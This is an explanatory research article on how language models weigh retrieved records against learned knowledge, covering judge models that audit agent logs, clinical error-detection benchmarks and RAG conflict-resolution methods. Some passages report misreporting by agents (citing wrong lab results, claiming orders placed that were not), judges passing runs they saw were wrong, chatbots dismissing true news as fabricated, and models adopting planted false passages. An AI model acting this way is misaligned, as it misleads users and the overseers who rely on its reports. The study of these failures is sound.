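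Showing the judges the agent's written reasoning as well didn't improve their overall score, and it made them worse at catching misreported values, where the agent cites a lab result that differs from the one the system returned. The reasoning may have repeated the wrong number to the judges or made it seem plausible. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

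Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based program with access to the full patient record. It checked, for instance, that each order was for the right patient and came after the required blood test. The table compares the faults it caught with those that most of the judges caught when they saw the full log.

| Injected fault | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
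| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Lab result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Lab result misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the model caught 97% of the faults. The combination works because rules and models miss different things. A program checks for a blood test every time, while a model can recognise a wrong drug code without a rule for it. For every type of fault except misreported lab results, at least one of the two methods caught all the cases. The dozen or so faults that both methods missed must therefore all have been misreported results, roughly one in five faults of that type.

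The 97% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had already passed the checker, so the checker could not raise any false alarms. Ghafouri also designed both the rules and the faults, and real errors may match the rules less closely. The judges do raise false alarms. If 1% of runs were faulty, three quarters of the best single judge's warnings would be false, and if 5% were faulty, more than a third would be.

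The benchmark's own grader shows how an evaluation can miss an unsafe process. It accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri deleted the required blood test, because the final order was still correct. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the checker also found nine in which the agent rightly placed no order but never looked up the result that would justify that decision.

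## When a record contradicts what the model has learned

A model's learned knowledge is another source with its own error rate, so when a record contradicts it, either may be wrong. Learned knowledge is reliable for well-known, stable facts, unreliable for obscure ones, and useless for anything private or more recent than the training data.

Suppose that, for some set of questions, the records are right 90% of the time, the model's learned knowledge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

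| | Learned knowledge right | Learned knowledge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Record right** | 63% of questions: either source will do | 27%: only the record gives the right answer |
| **Record wrong** | 7%: only learned knowledge gives the right answer | 3%: neither does |

A model that always follows the record gets 90% of the questions right, one that always follows its learned knowledge gets 70%, and one that always chooses correctly between them gets 97%. Both sources are wrong on the remaining 3%, where the best response is "I don't know". Following the record looks like a decent rule here because the records are usually right. If a poor search step or an attacker cut their accuracy to 50%, a model that followed the record would get 50%, one that followed its learned knowledge would still get 70%, and one that chose perfectly would get 85%.

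A model that always trusts the passage it is given, or always trusts what it has learned, would do badly on some real question sets. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, with and without passages. On SQuAD, whose questions are about particular Wikipedia paragraphs, the model got 31.2% right from learned knowledge and 94.2% with the paragraph. On NQ-Swap, whose makers replaced the right answer in each passage with a wrong one, it got 91.5% right from learned knowledge and 42.0% with the passage.

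### How often a record displaces a right answer

The fall to 42.0% happened even though the prompt warned the model that the passages might be misleading and told it to put the factually correct answer first. Jin and colleagues didn't run the same test with a neutral prompt, so the size of the warning's effect is unknown, but it clearly wasn't enough. Across their three sets of questions with false passages, 57.9% of answers repeated the false claim and 25.8% were right. Even when the prompt gave the opposite instruction, to answer strictly from the passage, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer to only 63.0% of the NQ-Swap questions.

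Jin and colleagues cite ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, which showed that models can adopt false claims from retrieved text even when they answer correctly without it.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how models' answers change as false passages replace true ones. She took 100 questions about common misconceptions and kept those that a model answered correctly without any passages, which left 74 for GPT-4o and about 50 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model then answered its questions again with three passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a model wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic tone. The table gives the share of these questions that each model no longer answered correctly.

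| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The first row is surprising because GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers even when nothing in the passages was deliberately false. Adding three false passages raised the loss to 42, so they account for only about a third of the headline 56.8% loss. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages, which software had selected, were sometimes noisy or incomplete.

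Her confidence scores suggest that those first losses were less serious than they looked. She rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less. Many of them were probably vague replies, which count as errors if they leave out the correct fact. With false passages, the models stated specific falsehoods. For example, they said the human brain has 97 billion neurons, though they had earlier given the accepted figure of 86 billion.

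A user can also be the one who contradicts the model. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, together with a claim about the answer from a user, a document or both. They measured two rates for single claims:

- how often a model keeps its right answer when the source asserts a wrong one
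- how often it adopts the source's right answer when its own was wrong

Depending on the questions and the source, the models on average kept 31–41% of their right answers and accepted 78–90% of right corrections. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if the first rate is below 50% and the second is not, and 67–96% of the models fit that definition. They call a model "selective" if both rates reach 50%. That bar is too low, because a model that chose at random between its own answer and the source's would meet it. On average, the models did show a little discernment, since they accepted right corrections more often than they abandoned right answers (59–69%).

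A document's claim influenced the model more than a user's claim did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The gap nearly disappeared when the claims referred to details of the question instead of only stating an answer. Telling one Qwen3 model to rely only on its own knowledge raised the share of correct answers it kept from 45% to 57%, without making it reject more true corrections. Fine-tuning on such conflicts had a larger effect, but it also reduced acceptance of true corrections.

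### True reports that models reject

All these tests would reward a model for relying less on the record. Google's Gemini 3 showed the danger of that in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it insisted they were fabricated (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first (dig.watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). Once Karpathy connected it to live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

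Like a missing log entry, an event's absence from what a model has learned counts against the event only if it would have been recorded. Training data can't mention anything that happened after it was collected, so the absence of a later event has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. A current date later than the training data isn't suspicious either, because developers release a model months after its data ends and people keep using it for months or years, so most of the current dates it is given should be later than anything in its training.

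Other users have noticed the same behavior. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, reports that the model's reasoning attributed correct 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario". These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens.

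A case from January 2026 looks similar but probably has a different cause. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google did not. Perplexity made its error worse by telling the user that any claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. ChatGPT's first answer was therefore probably wrong because it hadn't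 fetched a record, rather than because it disbelieved one.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested more recent models by planting a fabricated news article among the material they used to forecast events, and the models followed it. When the researchers asked four models directly about individual articles, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated ones as suspect, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The study concludes that models can't tell the two apart because they have no way to check events after their training.

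That is slightly too pessimistic, since a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2, but a flag is still far too weak to filter on. If one article in 20 were fabricated, only about 10% of the flagged articles would be fabricated, and dropping them all would discard nearly half of the real articles. The models trusted articles too much when making forecasts, but flagged too many real ones when asked to look for fakes.

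### Follow the document, or judge each case

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a document contradicts what it learned in training. Some train models to follow the document. Their best argument is that people supply documents because the training data lacks the information, such as a company's leave policy, a patient's potassium level, or last month's change to a law. If the model answers from its training instead, retrieval is pointless. Sometimes the user only wants to know what a document says, and then what the model learned is irrelevant even if it is right.

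Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use reinforcement learning for this. The reward depends on how much the model's answer relied on the evidence:

contribution = log P(answer | question, all documents) − log P(answer | question, all documents except the most important one)

If removing a document makes the answer much less likely, the model was using that document. The method ignores contributions below a threshold and divides the rest by the square root of the answer's length, so that the model can't get a higher reward by padding its answer. One version also gives no reward for a wrong answer. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way got 83.8% of questions right with documents and 27.9% without them. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size got 72.0% and 29.1%, so the trained model's advantage came entirely from its use of the documents.

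Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "faithfully wrong" under this aim, and that the reward may penalise a right answer that contradicts a false document. Checking the answer's correctness during training helps only if the training set contains false documents. Their training set came from two question sets with documents marked as supporting the right answer, so the model had little chance to learn when to disregard a document.

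*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a probe on the model's activations to detect whether a sentence conflicts with the model's learned knowledge. The probe was 80–89% accurate on question sets it hadn't been trained on. The paper's system, ProbeRAG, marks each conflicting sentence, and further training makes the model pay more attention to the marked text. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on simple questions from the ConFiQA benchmark from 49.0% to 91.7%.

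ConFiQA's passages contain altered facts, and its answer key treats them as correct. If a passage moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model would get credit for "Rome". The score of 91.7% therefore measures how often the model repeated false claims, which a test of factual accuracy would mark wrong. ConFiQA is scored this way because a planted falsehood and a fact that changed after training both contradict what the model learned, so an altered fact can stand in for a new one. For the same reason, the probe can detect a conflict but not which side is right. Developers could just as easily use it to make the model discount the marked sentences.

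ProbeRAG also says that models tend to favour their own knowledge, while Jin and colleagues and Yigit-Sert found them following false passages instead. Both can be true of different models and questions. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring. ConFiQA's harder questions require several steps of reasoning, so a model can fail to reach the passage's answer without having preferred its own.

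The other group wants trust to depend on the case, because retrieval sometimes returns false or irrelevant text and a model trained to follow documents has no defence against it. Jin and colleagues make the choice depend partly on whether the user asks for an answer from the document or for the truth. This distinction settles the easy cases, but not one where a doctor asks about a patient's allergies. The doctor wants the truth, but the chart is the only source of information about this patient, and it may be wrong.

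### TrustMargin: choosing between two finished answers

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, decide between the record and learned knowledge after the model has answered from each. Their method requires no training. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question without any passages (the direct answer, D), then answers it again with 20 retrieved passages (the retrieved answer, R).
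2. The model scores both answers under three prompts, which contain the question alone, the question with the passages, and the passages alone. Each score is the average log probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.
3. The prior margin is R's score minus D's score when the prompt contains only the question. It is usually negative, because D is what the model would have said anyway.
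4. For each answer, the method subtracts the score with the passages alone from the score with the question and passages. This removes credit that an answer gets just because the passages mention it a lot. The binding margin is R's result minus D's.
5. The method adds the prior margin to half of the binding margin, and chooses R if the total is above −1.5.

Suppose R scores −3.0 and D scores −1.0 on the question alone, so the prior margin is −2.0. With the question and passages, R scores −0.4 and D scores −2.6. With the passages alone, R scores −2.4 and D scores −3.0. The differences are 2.0 for R and 0.4 for D, so the binding margin is 1.6. Adding half of that to the prior margin gives a total of −1.2, and the method chooses R. If R had scored −1.0 with the passages alone, because the passages kept repeating the name, its difference would have been 0.6. The total would then have been −1.9,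 and the method would have kept D.

The threshold is below zero, so it favours retrieval, although Xu and colleagues describe it as conservative. Even if the passages give R no extra support, R is chosen unless the model assigns D more than about 4.5 times R's per-token probability.

TrustMargin chooses between a model's direct answer and its answer using retrieved text. Researchers tested it with three Llama models on two sets of questions, most of which require several facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, direct answers averaged 37.3 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, retrieved answers averaged 36.3, and TrustMargin averaged 42.6. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50.2, so TrustMargin achieved about 41% of the possible improvement over direct answers alone. For the smallest model, it achieved 25% of the possible improvement over the better single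 source. With the 8-billion-parameter model, TrustMargin kept the direct answer in 60% of the cases where it was better and chose the retrieved answer in 76% of the cases where that was better.

The method requires two answers for every question and up to six scoring passes, four of which include all the passages. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It can't help when both answers are wrong.

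There is little evidence on corrupted records. Xu and colleagues replaced some passages with random ones and found that the method relied less on retrieval when the corruption was heavy. But a random passage rarely offers a plausible answer. A false passage written for the question would support its false answer very specifically, so the binding margin would favour the passage.

### Intent-guided decoding: adjusting each word

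Jin and colleagues propose intent-guided decoding, a method that can intervene while the model is writing. At each step, the method computes the model's probabilities for every possible next token under three kinds of prompt. The first is the user's ordinary prompt with all the passages. The second tells the model to follow a short extract that software has picked from the passages. The third asks for an answer from memory, and the method averages over three wordings of it.

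Before writing, it compares a short answer from the extract with one from memory. It outputs the memory answer immediately if the answers differ, the three memory prompts largely agree, the memory prompts make the memory answer at least three times as likely as the extract's, and the user's prompt doesn't favour the extract's answer. Otherwise it adjusts the probabilities token by token:

final probability ∝ P(user's prompt) × [P(extract) / P(memory)]^λ

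A positive λ moves the answer towards the extract, and a negative λ moves it towards memory. The method sets λ in three steps.

1. It measures how far the extract and memory probabilities diverge. If they nearly agree, λ is zero and nothing changes.
2. It chooses a direction. It starts with a 90% probability of trusting the record if the user asked for an answer strictly from the text, or 30% if the user asked for the truth. It then adjusts this towards whichever side is more confident.
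3. It shrinks λ if the favoured side looks unreliable, either because the extract doesn't support its answer well or because the three memory answers disagree.

For the passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, suppose the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" are 2 to 1 from the user's prompt, 9 to 1 from the extract, and 1 to 9 from memory. Dividing the extract's odds by memory's odds gives 9 / (1/9) = 81. If λ is −0.4, the final odds for "Rome" are 2 × 81^(−0.4), or about 0.34, so "Paris" is favoured by nearly 3 to 1.

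The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B when the prompt asked for the truth.

| Question set | Passages | From memory | Ordinary answer with passages | Intent-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Sound | 37.2% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA | Sound | 65.6% | 90.2% | 85.6% |
| SQuAD | Sound | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| ConflictBank | False | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| NQ-Swap | False | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% |
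| CounterFact | False | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% |

The method recovered most of the answers that the false passages had displaced. An older method, which rates the model's confidence and picks a complete answer by a fixed rule, did about as well on ConflictBank and CounterFact but scored only 49.2% on SQuAD. When the prompt told the model to follow the text, intent-guided decoding raised its agreement with the false NQ-Swap passages from 63.0% to 81.0%.

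The method is worth using only if enough of the records are false. On average, this model gained about 44 points on the sets with false passages and lost about 5 on the sets with sound ones. If fewer than about one passage in ten were false, the losses would outweigh the gains. Across the five models in the study, this break-even share ranges from about 5% to 15%. Jin and colleagues' overall score gives sound and false passages equal weight, which makes the method look better than it would in a collection with few false passages.

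It also has to compute five sets of probabilities for each token instead of one, though four of them use shorter prompts. Jin and colleagues call this lightweight but report no running times.

Both methods treat the model's confidence in an old answer as a reason to keep it, and neither uses the record's date. If a country changed its prime minister after the training data ended, all three memory prompts would probably produce the former one's name. Intent-guided decoding could then output that name instead of the correct one in the record, even when asked for the truth. The method's tests don't measure this risk, because they include no set of true reports about facts that changed after training.

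## How tests with corrupted records are built and scored

Researchers made most of the false records in these experiments, because real records don't come with a list of their mistakes. The researchers' choices can determine the result. For example, ConfiQA gave models credit for repeating altered facts.

### One chart sentence, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model notices errors about allergies. The tester first chooses a record and confirms that it is correct, because otherwise a model could lose marks for finding a genuine mistake. For example, an invented discharge note might contain the sentence "The allergy clinic's skin test for penicillin was positive in 2019." Elsewhere, the note lists a penicillin allergy "confirmed by testing" and explains that the team chose doxycycline, which isn't a penicillin, because the skin test was positive.

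The tester then picks a type of error.

| Error type | Text of the corrupted note | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | "The allergy clinic's skin test for penicillin was negative in 2019." | It contradicts the allergy list and the reason for the doxycycline |
| Insertion | The original sentence, then "She took amoxicillin in 2022 without a reaction." | An uneventful course is hard to square with a positive test |
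| Omission | No sentence about the clinic | The note relies on a test but gives no date or clinic |
| False attribution | "The patient reports that a skin test for penicillin was positive in 2019." | Nothing, unless the reader also has the clinic's letter |

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of injecting errors into the benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues later used. For most of the texts, annotators took a multiple-choice exam question and wrote either the right option or a wrong one into the patient's story. The rest came from 488 real hospital notes. Software highlighted the medical terms, and in half of the notes, medical students replaced one term with a similar but wrong one.

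The tester must also check that the result is an error and that a reader could find it. In MEDEC's hospital notes, every injected error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to give a justification. The substitution above meets the contradiction requirement, but the false attribution doesn't, because nothing else in the note contradicts it. This requirement keeps the test fair but excludes the many real errors that contradict nothing else in the note. A tester who wants to include those can supply the clinic's letter as a second record.

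Expert review catches some failures at this stage. For *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn exam questions into pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Arabic, and two clinicians reviewed every note. They found problems in 5% to 12% of the notes, depending on the language. About 60% of the English problems were confusions between the categories "management" and "treatment", which are harmless for error detection. The Arabic problems included outdated procedures and corrections that didn't apply.

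Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists judged whether models had found errors in real reports, with 50 cases for each of four error types. At least one radiologist confirmed the error in 163 of the 200 cases, but both did in only 99. When testers inject errors, they know the corrupted notes contain them, but experts may still disagree about whether the notes assumed to be clean contain errors too.

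The tester keeps the original note to pair with the corrupted one. If a model corrupted the note, the same model should also rephrase the original without changing its meaning, as in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. Otherwise, a reader might recognise the corrupted note by its style.

To measure the effect of the source, the tester can add a line saying that either the allergy clinic or the front desk entered the sentence, and place that entry before or after the rest of the chart. Combining the true and false versions of the sentence with two sources and two positions gives eight prompts. Each source has to appear equally often with the true sentence and the false one. If the false sentence always came from the front desk, a model that read only the source labels would seem to be checking the content. The source should also have no existing reputation, which is why Schuster and colleagues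 dropped any personal name that had a Wikipedia page.

The last step is to grade the model's answers. "Does this note contain an error?" tests whether the model detects an error, and "Can she have amoxicillin?" tests whether it uses what it detects. Earlier experiments showed that a model can do the first without the second. For the clean note, the right answer to the second question is no, because of the positive test. For the corrupted note, the model should point out that the note contradicts itself and recommend checking the result with the clinic. A model that always recommends checking would get only the corrupted note right.

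### Invented patients and invented drugs

If a test uses real facts, a model can answer from learned knowledge without using the record, or reject a false record because it contradicts that knowledge. Invented entities, such as the fictional agencies that Ahdritz and Kleiman used in the SMeL Test, prevent both.

Inventing the patient in the discharge note rules out only prior knowledge of her. The model must still use the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin to identify the inserted sentence as suspicious. If the tester also invented the drug, medical knowledge would not help. Invented entities therefore suit tests of how models use sources better than tests of how they judge content.

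The main drawback of synthetic test records is that they are less realistic. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes wholly synthetic documents as logically simpler and more alike than real ones. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared CounterFact, a set of artificial passages, with DRUID, a set of real retrieved evidence. CounterFact's passages were shorter and easier to read, and often repeated the claim. Their supporting evidence also conflicted with the answer Llama 3.1 8B had given on its own in 97% of cases, compared with 58% for DRUID.

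Artificial falsehoods can also be more persuasive than natural ones. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) found that adversarial documents generated from scratch consistently did more damage than harmful documents already in circulation. A test built from generated documents is a fair model of an attack, but it probably overstates the harm from ordinary bad web pages.

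One compromise is to alter real documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* does this so that a model can't answer from memory but still has to read realistic text. *MemoReason* (2026) fills the same annotated templates with either real or fictitious facts, so the document's structure and the logic of the question don't change. Earlier studies often compared a fictitious set with an unrelated factual one, so a lower score might only have meant that the fictitious questions were harder. *MemoReason* still finds lower scores on the fictitious versions.

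Tests that swap a false fact into a record cover only cases where the record is wrong and the model's learned knowledge is correct. In real use, the model's knowledge is often out of date. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tests the reverse case, using questions that a model gets wrong on its own and real documents that contain the right answer. Models don't always correct their answers when given these documents.

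### Scoring the pair instead of the note

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, paired each corrupted note with a clean version to separate models that recognise errors from models that just flag errors often. They showed models one note at a time, asked whether it contained an error, and then compared the two verdicts for each pair, which gives four possible outcomes.

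| | Clean note passed | Clean note flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted note flagged** | Both correct | "Error" twice |
| **Corrupted note passed** | "No error" twice | Both wrong |

The Both-Correct Rate (BCR) is the share of pairs in the top left box:

BCR = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷₑ = 1 and ŷ_c = 0]

N is the number of pairs, ŷₑ is the verdict on the corrupted note and ŷ_c is the verdict on the clean one. Each verdict is 1 for "error" and 0 for "no error". The bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

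The BCR has an upper limit:

BCR ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

Sensitivity here is the share of corrupted notes that the model flags (Basta and colleagues use the word for a different measure), and specificity is the share of clean notes that it passes. The share of both-correct pairs can't exceed either one, because every such pair contains a flagged corrupted note and a passed clean note.

A model that always answers "error" shows why this matters. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its BCR is 0. But many benchmarks report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity). When half the notes are corrupted, this model has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so

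F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3

An F1 of 0.67 looks like moderate skill, although the model has none.

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of paired notes: the exam-based part of MEDEC, the English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench, and a Japanese benchmark called MedRECT. They ran each model with two prompts and two sampling methods. Averaged over all these conditions, 13 of the 15 models had a BCR below the 25% that coin tosses would achieve on balanced pairs. The best, Qwen 3 32B, reached 28.0%, and the worst, Gemma 3 4B, reached 4.6%. On the MEDEC pairs, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest BCRs.

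GPT-5 mini scored 42.3% on the MEDEC pairs, which means it misjudged at least one note in most pairs. The best open model scored 24.3%. GPT-5 mini was a small model from 2025, so current leading models may well do better.

"Below chance" makes the open models sound worse than they are. Adding sensitivity and specificity counts the both-correct pairs twice and the two same-answer boxes once. Subtracting 1, which is all four boxes together, leaves

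BCR − share of pairs with both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Guessing by coin toss would get both notes right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, a difference of zero. MedGemma 27B had a BCR of only 23.1%, but its sensitivity of 61.2% and specificity of 56.0% imply that it got both notes wrong in only about 6% of pairs. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about both roughly four times out of five. Its BCR is low because it usually gave both notes the same verdict, which is unsurprising since they share nearly all their text. Mistral 7B got both right and both wrong about equally often, so it showed no ability to tell the notes apart.

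The tendency to say "error" also depends on the prompt and the test set. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Part of that difference is justified, since about 64% of the Japanese notes contained errors, compared with half of the Chinese ones. When a second prompt told models to prefer "no error" if in doubt, seven of the models switched from flagging most notes to flagging few on at least one test set, but their BCR did not reliably improve. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the English MedErrBench pairs ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four set-ups, so a single run is a poor measure of a model.

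Recovering the pairs adds further noise. MEDEC doesn't say which notes belong together, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared words and found partners for 286 of 311 corrupted notes. The answer also appears either in the middle or at the end of a story in MEDEC, so some paired notes may differ in more than the error.

### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

The prompts asked each model to quote the text it considered wrong, so Zhang and Beheshti could check where the models located the errors. They focused on pairs in which a model flagged both notes. On the MEDEC pairs, the quotation from the corrupted note matched the altered sentence 69% of the time, while a sentence picked at random would match about 13% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted as wrong both the altered sentence in the corrupted note and the corresponding correct sentence in the clean one.

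Such a model would quote the skin test sentence from the discharge note whether the result was positive or negative. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can locate the relevant evidence but can't judge it.

The first half of that conclusion needs a stronger baseline than picking a sentence at random. In an exam-based note, the altered sentence usually gives the diagnosis or the treatment, where anyone who knew the format would look for a mistake. A model could therefore often quote that sentence without noticing anything wrong. The authors accept that prominent medical terms may explain part of the result. A better baseline would be how often a model picks the same sentence when it sees only the clean note and is asked where an error would most likely be. The model clearly failed to judge the note correctly in either case, because it also judged the correct version to be wrong.

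### When errors are rare

About half the notes in these tests contain an error, while in practice the share may be 1% or less. This hardly matters for sensitivity and specificity, which describe corrupted and clean notes separately. It matters a great deal for precision:

precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

where p is the share of notes that contain an error. This is Bayes' rule again, with the flag as the report and p as the prior. Suppose a detector flags 90% of faulty notes and passes 90% of sound ones. Among 1,000 notes of which 500 are faulty, it raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%. If only 10 are faulty, it raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to about 8%. The detector is the same in both cases.

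| Detector | Errors in 50% of notes | Errors in 5% | Errors in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (sensitivity 69%, specificity 51%) | 59% | 7% | 1% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 90% | 32% | 8% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 99% | 83% | 48% |

The share of correct flags also drops sharply on real radiology reports. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on 10,000 real reports in which only 6% of GPT-4's flags were right. In the paper's own test, OpenAI's o3 read 1,000 real reports with no injected errors. With a single prompt, it flagged 192 reports, and doctors confirmed an error in 12 of them.

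Kim and colleagues then used a small model to strip out headers and other text that had caused false alarms, which raised precision from 6.3% to 7.9%. Next, they had o3 list possible errors in one step and recheck them in another, which raised precision to 15.9%. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of which contained real errors, so the extra check removed false alarms without losing correct ones. Doctors read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors missed by every version is unknown.

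Even if only 1% of real notes contain errors, a tester can measure sensitivity and specificity on a balanced set and calculate precision for the realistic error rate, provided that the injected errors resemble real ones. But the clean half of the set must be large. If a model wrongly flags one of 100 clean notes, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and errors in 1% of notes, its precision could be anywhere from about 15% to above 90%. The two MedErrBench sets in the paired experiment have about 100 clean notes each.

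### Choosing, reporting both sides, or abstaining

A yes/no verdict on one note is easy to grade, but with several records, the right response depends on whether and how they disagree. If a test is positive in the clinic's letter but a clerk's summary of that letter lists it as negative, the model should follow the letter. If two clinics tested the patient and got opposite results, the model should report both. If no record mentions a test, the model should say that the chart doesn't show one.

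*EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflicting item according to whether a responsible response would answer, explain the disagreement or abstain. It also includes questions without conflicts, to check that a cautious system still answers when it should. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells models not to abstain just because documents disagree, if the documents still support an answer that takes the conflict into account.

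The marks for abstaining have to match this. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points, a model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If mistakes carry no penalty, a model can always expect to score higher by guessing than by abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In the made-up penicillin example, a single entry gave a probability of 67%, so the model should abstain and suggest a test. A second, independent entry raised the probability to 97%, so the model should then answer.

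Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer acknowledges disagreement. A model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as support. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

- CS-C is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
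- CS-R is the average, over all claims, of the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim.

Suppose three entries in a chart list a penicillin allergy, while a letter from the allergy clinic says testing ruled it out. A model answers that the patient is allergic to penicillin and doesn't smoke. Three documents support the first claim and one contradicts it, so its ratio is 1/4. Nothing contradicts the second claim, so its ratio is 0. CS-C is 1/2, and CS-R is (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. If the model instead wrote that three entries list an allergy but the clinic ruled it out, each document would support part of the claim, and both scores would fall to 0.

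This example also shows the main weakness of ConflictScore, which treats all documents as equally reliable, as its authors acknowledge. The three entries may be copies of one another, and the clinic's test is much better evidence than any of them. A discerning model might therefore answer that the patient is not allergic, which one document supports and three contradict. CS-R would then rise to 0.375, three times the score for the uncritical answer. The score measures whether a model reports a disagreement, not how well it resolves one.

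Scoring an answer claim by claim can also penalise a balanced answer. "The entries list an allergy" and "the clinic ruled it out" may each count as one-sided, even if the answer gives both sides. This may be why detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims had little effect when three models wrote reports from conflicting documents. GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C fell only from 0.513 to 0.502, and Qwen3 32B's rose from 0.539 to 0.558.

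The conflict labels were more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models answered from ten web documents, then tried again after seeing which of their claims the documents contradicted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only prompted to consider the evidence carefully. Where its documents conflicted, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several documents contradicted the first.

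### The order of the records

A model's answer can also depend on which record it reads first. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models two documents on a contentious yes/no question, one supporting each answer. Llama 3.1 70B kept its original answer 3.5% more often when the document that agreed with it came first. Amirshahi also found that verdicts on scientific claims and news rumours changed with document order.

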